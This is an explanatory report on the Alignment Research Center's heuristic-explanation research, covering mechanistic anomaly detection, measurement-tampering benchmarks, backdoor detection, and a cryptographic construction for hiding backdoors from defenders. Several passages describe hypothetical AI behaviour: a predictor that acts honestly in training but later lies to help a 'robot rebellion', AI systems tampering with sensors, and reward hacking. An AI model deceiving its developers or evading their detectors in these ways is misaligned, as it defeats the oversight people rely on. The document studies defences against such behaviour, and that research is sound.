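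As a simpler place to start, the paper proposes Boolean circuits. These are fixed sequences of operations on 0s and 1s, and the task is to estimate how often the final output is 1 when the inputs are random. In the paper's example there are three inputs, and the output is 1 when exactly one of two AND gates gives 1. Each AND gate gives 1 with probability 3/8. If they are unrelated, the output is 1 with probability

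(3/8 × 5/8) + (5/8 × 3/8) = 30/64, or about 47%

The gates share an input, though, so they tend to agree. The output is actually 1 for only two of the eight possible inputs, or 25%. Given an argument based on the shared input, an estimator should move its estimate towards 25%. Like a circuit, a neural network is a long sequence of simple operations, so an estimator that can't handle small circuits is unlikely to work on networks.

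### Why ARC did not wait for proofs

An estimate only has to account for the relationships people have found, while a proof has to rule out any they might have missed. The paper illustrates the size of this difference with 15 balls that start on the left half of a frictionless pool table, each moving at one metre per second in a random direction. Calculating the exact probability that most of them are on the left after 20 seconds means following 60 numbers, four for each ball. If the balls are unrelated apart from their collisions, following the four numbers for a typical ball is enough, and the probability is almost exactly 50%.

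The same calculation works for 10²⁰ gas molecules, but it would be completely wrong about a physical system in which complex life evolved. Proving the estimate correct for a large system would in effect require proving that life hardly ever arises there.

Christiano and colleagues suspected that most true statements have no proof. For example, a function might give a 0 or a 1 for each whole number, with no pattern. It is almost certain that, at every point past the hundredth value, more than 1% of the values so far are 1s, but a proof would need a pattern to work with. They also doubted that anyone had reason to expect proofs of even very simple properties of very small neural networks.

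AI systems have since proved far more than most people expected in 2022. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) describes how the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved that hypothesis and a generalised version of it in November 2026, in about 17 million lines of computer-checked code. The 2022 paper had cited the generalised version as unproved but supported by heuristic arguments, so the proof is also a success for heuristic arguments. It is less clear that the proof makes proofs about networks more likely, because nobody chooses a network's weights to make theorems about them easy to prove. According to the paper, number theory has flourished because the primes have structure that proofs can use, and mathematicians avoid subjects that lack it.

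ARC had better grounds for expecting heuristic arguments to exist. Its researchers sampled from Wikipedia's list of 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warned against taking the figure too seriously, since they were judging their own arguments by informal standards. Mathematicians also tend to eventually find an explanation for any pattern they notice. *The Goldbach conjecture is probably correct*, an earlier forum discussion, includes an offer of $500 for interesting cases where a simple heuristic argument misleads. The best example found there was Pafnuty Chebyshev's 1853 observation that slightly more primes leave a remainder of 3 than of 1 when divided by 4. Even this pattern has an explanation. Primes and their powers, taken together, should split evenly between the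 two remainders, but the square of an odd prime always leaves 1, so more of the primes themselves have to leave 3.

The paper barely discusses AI until its last appendix, which presents heuristic arguments as a third way to analyse a network. Interpretability research tries to make a network understandable to people, which may fail if the network doesn't work in a way they can understand. Formal verification requires certainty. *ARC paper*, a summary by an outside researcher (Jenner, 2022), places heuristic arguments between the two, because a machine could check them without anyone having to understand them, and they might be much easier to find than proofs. ARC hoped to use them to estimate the chance of failures too rare for testing to reveal, and to detect when a model gives a familiar answer for an unfamiliar reason.

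For either purpose, the quality of an estimate depends on the arguments behind it. A model that behaves well only during training has an internal structure that nobody has noticed. Without an argument that identifies this structure, an estimator could produce as confident an estimate for that model as the simple calculation did for x and x + 1.

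## From late 2022: using explanations to tell when a model is right for the wrong reason

In late 2022 Christiano proposed a way to apply heuristic arguments to the SmartVault. If a developer can explain why a model normally predicts that the diamond will appear on camera, the developer can check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction in a new case. If it doesn't, the model may be predicting what a hacked camera will show. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. Other researchers have built detectors that work well on some models, but without the kind of explanation ARC had in mind. By 2026 ARC had largely stopped pursuing the idea.

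### The normal reason

The method starts from training data in which the diamond always appears on camera because it is there. For these cases, the model predicts millions of pixels that form a picture of a diamond, consistent across several camera angles and from one moment to the next. The Alignment Research Center wanted to explain this pattern using only the weights and the inputs, without appealing to the fact that training rewarded the model for matching reality. For a predictor that simulates physics, this explanation, π, might be that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms, so the picture stays the same as long as the atoms do.

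Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. π no longer explains why the picture stays the same, because the atoms have changed. If the robber feeds the cameras a recording, the light doesn't come from those atoms. Even an atom-for-atom replica would fail the test. The atoms of a diamond normally stay put because small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas the robber caused an enormous disturbance that happened to end in the same arrangement. Christiano thought it might be impossible to steal the diamond and leave the normal explanation intact.

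Anomaly detection compares how the model handles one input with how it handles others, so nobody has to find the diamond inside the model. A computer could make this comparison even if π were far too long for anyone to read. People only have to supply the training cases and say what a good outcome looks like on camera. The direct translator, by contrast, had to match human concepts to the predictor's, which is very hard to specify if the two have little in common.

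One of ARC's suggested test problems uses a Game of Life grid with two sensors on a diagonal. In training, whenever the second sensor registers a live cell 200 steps after the first, the cause is a single glider, a small pattern of cells that travels from one sensor to the other. In a new case, two separate gliders might hit the sensors with the same timing. The anomaly detector should flag this case as different without being given a definition of a glider.

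Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. ARC cared about how the model processes an input, so a strange-looking one could pass and an ordinary-looking one could fail. If f(x) is a number that measures some property of the model's output on input x, and x* is a new input, the task is to find how much of

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the mechanisms that make f vary in training.

Christiano hoped that the same test would catch deceptive alignment. He imagined a video predictor whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. During training it always chooses to predict honestly, so its outputs vary only with its beliefs about the world. After release it chooses false predictions that will help a robot rebellion, so its outputs start to vary with its strategy. If the test raised an alarm at that point, the developer could shut the system down and retrain it, although even a temporary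 shutdown could be catastrophic in some situations.

### Which reasons count as normal

A real model would have many reasons for predicting a safe diamond. Even with carefully chosen training data, it might give tampering a tiny probability, and a complete explanation would then include tampering without labelling it as bad. ARC proposed picking a small number, ε, larger than the share of the behaviour due to all the bad reasons combined. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the training behaviour could then be the complete set of good ones. The detector flags a new prediction if at least one such set fails to explain it.

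For example, suppose the diamond appears safe in training because nobody tries to steal it (70% of the time), because the lock holds (29.9%) or because someone has tampered with the camera (0.1%). Let ε be 1%. The first two reasons account for 99.9% of the behaviour, so the detector can leave out tampering, and it will flag a new case that depends on tampering. It can't leave out the lock, because the other reasons cover only 70.1%, so it accepts a new case in which the lock holds. But if the lock had accounted for only 0.5% of the training behaviour, the detector would flag that case too.

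The rule also fails if the detector can divide reasons arbitrarily. It could split "the lock holds" into "the lock holds on every day except today" and "the lock holds today", then leave out the second part, and it would flag everything. ARC therefore needed explanations that divide only into natural parts, like the terms of a sum.

A more serious problem is that the detector may flag useful new behaviour. If nobody attempts a robbery in the training data, and the AI later stops a robber with an ingenious defence, the diamond appears safe for a reason that was absent from training. The detector may flag this just as it would flag a hacked camera. That may be acceptable when the aim is to catch deceptive alignment, since people can examine the unfamiliar cases. It is much worse for the SmartVault, whose owner wants defences that people could not have invented.

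Christiano suggested using a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When a new defence works, the camera and the plate agree because the diamond is still there, which is also why they agree in training. Any explanation of both the training data and the two new readings must therefore also explain why the new readings agree. When a robber fakes both readings, an explanation can account for each one separately without explaining why they agree. A detector could flag only the cases where the agreement can be left unexplained. ARC put the proposal on hold because it depended on unsettled details of heuristic arguments.

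### Finding explanations and telling mechanisms apart

The plan required ARC to define what counts as an explanation, find one for a given model, and check whether it covers a new case. In ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, Christiano expected significant progress within six months on defining explanations and checking new cases. He considered finding explanations the main technical risk.

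Christiano argued that finding such explanations might be feasible. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. An explanation of that size would be useless to a person, but a computer might build it alongside the model, adjusting the explanation each time training adjusts the weights. However, some explanations are much larger than the thing they explain. The rules of the Game of Life take perhaps 200 bits to write, while a regularity in the grid might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. Christiano replied that such a pattern can cause a common regularity only if it often arises by chance as the model runs, so a search that uses as much computation as the model should also find it. He called the general claim plausible but had neither a proof nor a clear counterexample.

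Christiano regarded this as a fairly modest goal for interpretability research, because nobody would have to understand the explanations. If even these explanations were too hard to find, interpretability research would probably run into the same obstacle.

The other risk was that two different mechanisms might be impossible to tell apart efficiently. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers. To test n, pick a smaller number a and divide aⁿ by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. Every prime passes, and most other numbers soon fail, but 561 passes for every a even though it equals 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 2, 10 and 16, which are one less than its factors, all divide 560 by coincidence. Numbers like this are called Carmichael numbers. If an AI uses the Fermat test to search for a prime with some further property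 that few primes have, it may return a Carmichael number instead, much as the SmartVault's planner may return a plan that fools the camera.

A better test separates the two. Dividing 2⁵⁶⁰ by 561 leaves 1, as it would if 561 were prime. Halving the exponent gives 2²⁸⁰, which also leaves 1, but halving it again gives 2¹⁴⁰, which leaves 67. So the square of 67 leaves 1 when divided by 561. If n is prime, the only positive numbers smaller than n whose squares leave 1 when divided by n are 1 and n − 1, so 561 can't be prime.

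In every case Christiano knew of, a known efficient test could separate two clearly distinct mechanisms. But people didn't find the better prime tests until the 1970s, and ARC wanted an automatic method that could derive something similar from the Fermat test alone. He gave about a 20% chance that some precise version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

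If no efficient test exists, the problem extends well beyond ARC's plan. Gradient descent could not produce an honest reporter even from perfect labels, because there would be no efficient computation for it to learn. Interpretability would fail for the same reason. In a sense, the model would not contain the knowledge of whether the people on camera were really happy. Developers might still protect themselves by installing so many sensors that faking them all would be harder than doing the job properly. Christiano found relying on this frightening, because the most capable AI systems would in effect want to tamper with the sensors, and only the defenders' greater physical power would stop them.

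### How it fitted into the wider plan

Jacob Hilton's October 2024 overview for the Alignment Research Center divides most of the work on intent alignment into two problems, eliciting latent knowledge and alignment robustness. A system's alignment is robust if it keeps trying to do what its operators want even on inputs unlike its training data. Deceptive alignment is the standard example of a robustness failure.

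ARC hoped that heuristic explanations would help both to make models more robust and to elicit their latent knowledge. For robustness, a developer could use them to estimate how likely a model is to produce a disastrous output, and choose a more robust model. For latent knowledge, ARC relied on what Hilton calls mechanism distinction, which means noticing that a model's report was produced in an abnormal way, for example through human simulation. Its most promising form was mechanistic anomaly detection, which could also improve robustness by catching a deceptive model when it changes its behaviour. A variant called safe distillation needs a formal specification of the knowledge the developer wants to extract.

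Without mechanism distinction, ARC would have no clear route from explanations back to the latent knowledge problem.

### Experiments with simpler detectors

Christiano encouraged others to start experimenting before the theory was ready. Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, built a close version of the SmartVault. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) generated short Python programs in which a protector and a robber act on a vault that contains a "Diamond" object. Three measurements check the vault's shine, hardness and printed description. These are always right in the simple programs, but in the harder ones the robber might take the diamond and leave an equally hard rock while other code fakes the shine and the description.

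Language models first learned to predict the three measurements. A detector then had to distinguish cases where all three were correct from cases where tampering had made all three wrong, without seeing the true answers for any of the hard programs. One of the best methods trained a probe to recognise when the measurements disagreed. Disagreement is probably a sign of tampering that altered only some of the measurements, so the probe might also recognise tampering that altered all three.

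Four methods clearly beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs. The disagreement probe also did best on stories about an AI that might deceive an auditor, though it was far from perfect. But no method beat the simplest baselines at spotting faulty code that passed its tests, which was the most realistic of the four tasks. Roger and colleagues noted that this task had no failed tampering to learn from, and the model was also poor at predicting the test results. The experiments also included no attempts to evade the detector, which a powerful planner's search might produce.

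EleutherAI, an AI research group, returned to its "quirky" models, which answer correctly for Alice and make systematic mistakes for Bob. The score used here and below is the chance that a detector ranks a random anomalous case as more suspicious than a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. EleutherAI first reported an average of 0.95, but a detector could get that by noticing that the name in the prompt wasn't Alice. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) therefore used 16 names for each kind of behaviour. They trained detectors on easy questions with some of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with new names.

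The best detector, which had access to unlabelled examples of the test questions, averaged 0.936 on Mistral 7B and 0.791 on the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. Without those examples, as when a developer has to catch a failure the first time it happens, the best averages were 0.852 and 0.762. Some detectors were perfect on addition, subtraction and multiplication for both models. On questions about city populations, the best score was 0.987 for Mistral but only 0.581 for Llama, even though Llama had learned to answer differently for Bob. No detector worked across all models and tasks. Using different ways to score the activations also helped little, because tasks that were hard for one detector were usually hard for the others.

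In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) came closer to ARC's question by asking how well a set of trusted examples accounts for the model's output on a new input. Their method makes many small random changes to the weights and records how each change affects the loss on the trusted examples and on the new input. If the losses rise and fall together, the model is probably using the same internal mechanism for both. If they don't, the detector flags the input.

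They tested this mainly on backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. Christiano had recommended backdoors as a clean test because a backdoored model is sure to contain two different mechanisms. In one of Keenan and colleagues' examples, an image model outputs "airplane" either because the picture shows an airplane or because it contains a small checkerboard. Across seven kinds of attack and four image datasets, the method averaged 0.93 on a standard measure of defence, against 0.83 for the next best method. On language models it scored at least 0.98 on the detection scale used above, even when an attacker had disguised the activations well enough to defeat other detectors.

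This is strong evidence that software can tell some mechanisms apart without anyone understanding them. The result may not carry over to deceptive alignment. Keenan and colleagues argue that their method works because a backdoor must rely on weight changes that hardly affect normal behaviour, or ordinary testing would reveal it. Christiano's paperclip-loving predictor behaves well in training by using the same knowledge and planning that it later uses to deceive, so the two behaviours might be much harder to separate. The method also infers a shared mechanism from correlations across random samples, whereas ARC wanted to deduce it from the weights.

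### On the back burner

In June 2026 ARC's Michael Winer wrote that nobody had turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, "let alone provided serious evidence for it". Winer could not explain how it would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could, though many colleagues remained optimistic. Winer thought that if it worked, it would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how developers score it.

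Christiano had hoped for significant progress within six months. Three and a half years after he expressed that hope, ARC still had no exact statement of what it wanted to prove. Winer lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan and describes it as "mostly on the back burner". ARC was concentrating instead on why models get a low loss, which it would need to understand before it could say that a model got a low loss for the wrong reason.

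## 2023 to early 2025: attempts to say what counts as an explanation

To detect predictions made for the wrong reason, ARC needed an exact definition of a reason. In early 2023 it had a list of six properties that a heuristic estimator should have, but no estimator with all six. Over the next two years its researchers tried to build one for a very simple problem, devised a way to score explanations, and looked for a further property that would narrow the search. They also studied how well a program's structure can be hidden, and came to think that examining a trained network might not be enough to explain it.

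### Tables with missing entries

In May 2023 ARC offered $5,000 for a solution to either of two problems about incomplete tables of numbers. Both grew out of the earlier example in which the square of X − 2Y + Z had an estimated average of −1.2. The known averages of the products in that example form a table with a gap:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.9 | ? |
| Y | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Z | ? | 0.9 | 1 |

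Filling the blank with 0 caused the problem. With any value from 0.62 to 1, the square of every combination of X, Y and Z has an average of at least 0. Mathematicians call a table with this property positive semidefinite.

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for matrix completion problems* poses two problems. The first is to find a fast way to tell whether a partly filled table has any positive semidefinite completion. The second starts from a known matrix A and some entries of AAᵀ, the table of dot products between the rows of A. A valid completion always exists, because AAᵀ is one, and the task is to find one without computing all of AAᵀ.

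The time limit made the problem hard. Working out m entries of a table with n rows takes about nm multiplications. ARC wanted the completion to take about nm steps too, so that using an argument would take no longer than making it. With 1,000 rows and 5,000 known entries, the limit is about five million steps, while computing the full table in the ordinary way takes hundreds of millions. ARC would also have paid for a proof that no algorithm could be that fast.

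The same situation arises with the variance of a neural network's output, which depends on how the units vary together. There are far too many pairs of units to check. ARC described the problem as very close to one of the simplest cases where it had no reasonable estimator that ran fast enough.

Nobody solved either problem completely. The Alignment Research Center's *Matrix completion prize results*, from December 2023, lists three awards of $500 for partial progress. ARC had asked for algorithms in which each extra decimal place of precision adds only a little work. Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos won one of the awards for a comment under *Prizes for matrix completion problems*, where they doubted that any algorithm could meet this requirement. Christiano now guessed that each extra place would have to multiply the work. A few weeks later, *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment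 Research Center Matrix Completion Problems* (Angell, 2024) presented solutions that met this weaker standard.

By then ARC had changed what it wanted from an estimator. It had previously hoped that, once an argument supplied some entries of AAᵀ, the estimator would produce a single completed table that never gave a square a negative average. ARC's Eric Neyman had meanwhile proved a related limit. Even when an argument proves that a formula is never negative for any number x, no fast estimator can keep its estimates at 0 or above for every x and also meet ARC's other requirements, unless P = PP. If P = PP, there would be fast algorithms for counting problems that nearly all computer scientists consider intractable.

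ARC therefore settled for a guarantee about one case at a time. In the table above, the estimator may leave the blank at 0 until someone asks about X − 2Y + Z and points out that its square can't be negative. It then has to revise the blank, and may have to revise it again for the next combination. This keeps ARC's requirement that estimates respect proofs, but gives up the hope that an estimator's values for all the quantities would be consistent with each other at once.

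### Counting surprise in bits

ARC also needed a way to judge which of two explanations of a network is better. For proofs, the natural way is to compare their length and the tightness of the bounds they establish. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others trained a small network to pick the largest of several numbers, then proved lower bounds on its accuracy. Checking every possible input gives the exact accuracy but makes the proof extremely long. A one-line proof shows only that the accuracy is at least 0%. Between these extremes, proofs that used the network's structure gave better bounds for their length, so a short proof with a tight bound is a sign of understanding.

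ARC had supported that work but did not expect it to scale, and Jacob Hilton explained why in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (June 2024). As ARC had argued in 2022, a proof has to rule out relationships that nobody has found, such as a neuron that cancels another neuron's signal. Each one it can't rule out loosens the bound. ARC wrote a heuristic explanation for the network that picks the largest number. The explanation estimated the errors that the proofs had bounded, and its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' bounds did.

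Hilton's scoring method, surprise accounting, replaces a proof's length and the tightness of its bound with two amounts of surprise, measured in bits. One bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss.

Total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

An explanation is scored by adding two quantities, and a lower total is better. The first is the surprise of the explanation itself, which counts how many things had to turn out a particular way for no apparent reason. The second is how unlikely the behaviour would still be by chance, given the explanation.

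Hilton's example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. The inputs feed into two halves, each a tree of seven AND and OR gates with NOT gates scattered along the wires. A final gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as correctly calling 256 coin tosses.

The last gate in the circuit is an OR. It could have been an AND, so this observation adds 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, so each of the 256 results now adds only log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415 bits.

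The NOT gates have a pattern too. Where the inputs enter, a wire in one half has a NOT exactly when the matching wire in the other half doesn't. Further in, either both matching wires have a NOT or neither does. Stating this pattern takes 15 bits, one for each pair of wires. The pattern makes the two halves slightly more likely to give different outputs. This raises the chance that the final OR gives TRUE from 75% to about 78%, but the total hardly changes.

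The bottom half also has an OR wherever the top half has an AND, and vice versa. Together with the pattern of NOTs, this means the bottom half always gives the opposite of the top half, because "not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)". One of the two is therefore always TRUE, which leaves no surprise to explain.

| What the explanation points out | Bits to state it | Bits left over | Total |
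|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The best explanation here is a proof, but it need not be. For a circuit that scrambles data, the best explanation may be that its output behaves like coin tosses. For a network that has only memorised answers, it can be a table of those answers. Hilton suggested deciding when to stop looking by comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation used to produce the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

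An explanation found this way can establish more than the evidence that prompted it. Suppose random tests show only that the circuit gives TRUE at least 99% of the time. The 23-bit explanation probably still takes the fewest bits, and it shows that the circuit never gives FALSE. ARC hoped for the same benefit with a language model whose worst behaviour is too rare to test for.

The bit counts depend on an arbitrary choice, though. Noticing the OR gate takes 1 bit only because Hilton assumed that the gate had to be an AND or an OR. If it could have been any of the 16 possible two-input gates, the same observation would take 4 bits. In a circuit this small the choice doesn't affect which explanation scores best, but someone scoring explanations of a large network would have to say what the network might have looked like instead, and in 2024 ARC had no principled way to do so.

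For real networks, Hilton proposed a general-purpose explanation with adjustable parameters, which gradient descent would tune to minimise total surprise. He expected that this tuning would have to happen while the network was training, because someone who sees only the finished network can't tell how much optimisation produced it or whether it contains a backdoor.

### Errors that an estimator cannot foresee

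Surprise accounting compares explanations but doesn't specify how an estimator should combine them. In October 2024 Christiano and colleagues proposed another requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. They illustrated this with the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point in √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Without any arguments, the estimator assigns each digit 4.5, the average of 0 through 9, so its estimate of the sum is 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A proof that the next digit is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs the estimate is 78, the correct sum.

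Before the first proof arrives, the next estimate could be anything from 85.5 to 94.5. The estimator's best guess at that next estimate should be 90, its current one. If it could foresee an increase, it should have increased the estimate already. Writing G for the estimator, Π for a set of arguments and Π′ for a smaller set taken from it, the rule is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

Christiano and colleagues call this iterated estimation, after the law of iterated expectations in probability theory. They add a stricter rule, error orthogonality, under which the error in one estimate must not be related to any other estimate made from the same arguments. For example, a forecaster who predicts too little rain whenever she predicts strong wind breaks this rule, because she could use her wind forecast to correct her rain forecast.

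Both rules are appealing but hard to use, because they concern the estimator's guesses about itself. A programmer could satisfy the first without improving the estimator's reasoning, by adding a special case that returns its present estimate whenever someone asks for an estimate of a future one. Even the simplest question that either rule covers contains the estimator's entire code, so the rules give little guidance on how to answer ordinary questions.

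Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a version without self-reference, which they call accuracy. Over a collection of similar expressions, an accurate estimator's errors must average 0 and be unrelated to a chosen set of predictors. Suppose Y = 2a + 3b, where a and b are unrelated random numbers that average 0. The estimate 3b is right on average, but its error, 2a, can be predicted from a. Linear regression, the standard way to fit a weighted sum to data, removes errors like this, so it looked like a natural way to merge several arguments into one estimate.

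It ran into trouble on two fairly simple problems. One was to find the average product of several related quantities, each with a bell-shaped distribution. For four quantities the answer is

c₁₂c₃₄ + c₁₃c₂₄ + c₁₄c₂₃

where c₁₂ measures how the first two vary together, and so on for every way of sorting the four into pairs. For twenty quantities there are 654,729,075 terms. Some very large groups of terms are quick to add up because they factor into products, so each such group gives a partial estimate. To merge two partial estimates by regression, though, the estimator has to know how many terms they share. The paper proves that finding this number is as hard as counting all the solutions to an arbitrary logical formula. Random sampling can give approximate weights, but it may take far too long when the groups overlap heavily. The researchers conjectured that no efficient method of any kind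 could merge such estimates with perfect accuracy, but they did not prove it.

The other problem was the permanent of a square table, which is the sum of all the products someone can form by taking one entry from each row and each column. Christiano and colleagues had three rough estimates, based on the row totals, the column totals and the total of the whole table. Regression merges them accurately but can give absurd answers. For a 3 × 3 table with a 1 in one corner and 0 everywhere else, the permanent is 0, and the merged estimate is negative. There is a more sensible formula for tables without negative entries,

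row estimate × column estimate ÷ whole-table estimate

which gives 0 here. It starts from the whole-table estimate and corrects it once because the entries must come from different rows and again because they must come from different columns. But this formula fails the accuracy test.

The researchers concluded that accuracy was the wrong requirement. Their most basic objection was that someone has to choose the collection of expressions, and the choice seems arbitrary. They still thought that a good estimator, if one exists, should be unable to predict its own errors, but they had no precise version of this idea that satisfied them. The older requirements, linearity and respect for proofs, were too weak on their own. For Boolean circuits, an existing algorithm satisfies both, yet uninformative arguments change its estimates.

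ARC then turned to a more practical approach, activation modelling. A developer would train one statistical model of all the activations inside a network, rather than collect separate arguments and merge them. A crude version would fit a bell-shaped distribution to each layer. A good explanation would have to be consistent from one layer to the next and account for the network's behaviour, such as its low loss. Without an explanation, the estimator should predict as high a loss for a trained network as for a random one, so an explanation succeeds if it lowers the predicted loss to the true value. ARC knew that bell-shaped distributions were far too simple and had not found a rich enough class of models.

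### Programs that hide their structure

All this assumes that a network's structure is there for someone to find. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, examined when a hidden behaviour can escape even a defender who has the whole program. They turned the question into a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker picks a function f from some agreed class, and a source of random inputs.
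2. Chance picks one input, x*, as the trigger.
3. The attacker picks another function from the class, f*, which gives a different answer from f on the trigger but differs from it on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The trigger has to be random, and the attacker must choose f before seeing the trigger. Otherwise the attacker could start with a function that has an odd exception at the trigger and produce f* by moving the exception elsewhere. The two functions would then look equally suspicious, and no defender could do better than guess.

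If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on how flexible the class is. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, d, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, d is 1 for the class of functions that answer 1 for every number above some cutoff and 0 otherwise. These functions can give either answer on a single number, but for two numbers, none answers 1 on the smaller and 0 on the larger. The paper proves that the defender's chance of losing grows in proportion to d × ε until it reaches 50%, the chance of losing by guessing. The defence is therefore reliable when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

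To win, the defender runs the suspect function on a modest number of random inputs, few enough that they probably miss the altered ones, and learns a replacement function from the outputs. If the two functions disagree on the input in question, that suggests a backdoor. Repeating this many times and taking a majority vote makes the verdict more reliable. An attacker who alters very few inputs has to choose an unusual function, and the relearned function tends not to reproduce what is unusual about it.

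With realistic computing power, this strategy still works for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Sometimes defence is even easier than learning. A decision tree answers by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, and only about one in a million uniformly random inputs will follow a particular path of 20 questions. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must therefore involve a very long path, so the defender can follow the given input through the tree and raise an alarm if the path is too long. This takes no longer than running the tree once. ARC wanted this kind of defence most, because it checks how the function reached its answer.

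But for Boolean circuits in general, no efficient defence exists if two standard cryptographic assumptions hold, one of which is that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This kind of obfuscation scrambles a program's code without changing its behaviour. If two programs have the same size and behaviour, nobody with feasible computing power can tell which of them a scrambled version came from.

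To win the game, the attacker starts with a function whose answers look random to anyone without a secret key, builds the key into a program, and obfuscates the program to get f. To make f*, the attacker alters the key so that it works on every input except the trigger, adds an instruction to give the wrong answer on the trigger, and obfuscates the result. The obfuscation hides the extra instruction. The altered key doesn't reveal the right answer on the trigger, so the wrong one looks just as random as any other. An efficient defender can beat random guessing by only a negligible amount, even with the complete program and, half of the time, the trigger.

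A large enough neural network can compute any circuit, so this result rules out any method that would always find a hidden trigger by reading the finished weights. Christiano and colleagues thought ordinary training was unlikely to produce this particular construction, but they found it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in a looser sense.

They studied backdoors as a model of deceptive alignment, with f as a cooperative AI system and the trigger as a cue that training is over. The comparison is imperfect, because a deceptive model need not use a random cue. Relearning may also be a poor defence against deception, since a process much like learning produced it. A defence based on examining the mechanism seemed more promising, but ARC had very few examples beyond decision trees. ARC's Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that defeats one obvious defence of this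 kind, which is to check whether any gate receives an unusual combination of signals. Every gate in his formula receives every combination at least one time in eight.

The defender in the game also lacks a record of the whole training process, which a real developer can keep. Anyone who had seen the attacker's original key could compute the right answer on the trigger and catch the backdoor at once. ARC hoped that the training record might let a developer do the same.

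### The no-coincidence conjecture

Obfuscation can make an explanation impractical to find. A more basic worry is that some behaviours might have no explanation. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, has proposed that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. For example, if 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, mathematicians would expect to discover why, even if they never managed a proof.

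The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns this into an exact conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input. For a circuit that maps 3n bits to 3n bits, the coincidence, P, is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

Suppose n is 10, so the circuit handles 30 bits. About a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit shuffled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so on average about a thousand would. The chance that none would is roughly e to the power −1,024, a number with more than 400 zeros after the decimal point. For general n, the chance is about e to the power −2ⁿ.

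Some circuits do have the property, for obvious reasons. One that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones. ARC conjectured that there is always some reason, and that it can be written down fairly briefly. More precisely, the conjecture is that there is a verifier V, an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, takes a reversible circuit C and a string of advice π, and meets two conditions:

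- For every circuit C that has property P, there is some π, of length at most polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

In this setting π is the explanation and V checks it. V doesn't have to be right every time. A circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest with no visible pattern has about a 37% chance of having property P, so having it would not be an outrageous coincidence. V must accept the circuits of this kind that have P by luck, so it will probably also accept many similar ones that lack it. This is allowed as long as the circuits V wrongly accepts are rare among random circuits.

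ARC discarded simpler versions before settling on this one. It first considered circuits that always output 1, but many natural kinds of deep random circuit nearly always give a constant output, and V could succeed without any explanation by trying a few inputs. The property P is much harder to test that way, because the inputs that violate it can be rare among exponentially many.

If the second condition required 100% instead of 99%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which roughly means that whenever a circuit never does a certain thing, there is a short proof that it never does. Most complexity theorists think NP = coNP is false. ARC's conjecture is much weaker because V may make mistakes. ARC believes it because of Gowers's intuition rather than any of the usual evidence in complexity theory. Some of the researchers ARC consulted shared the intuition and others did not.

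ARC suspected that if the conjecture is true, it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by luck. Researchers might still find a verifier that seems to work. ARC also thought the conjecture was more likely to be true for an uninteresting reason than false for an uninteresting reason. V might rely on a trick unrelated to structure. The conjecture concerns circuits, so even a proof would not show that trained networks have usable explanations. A disproof would matter more directly, since ARC said it might then lose confidence that networks are explainable and look for a new direction.

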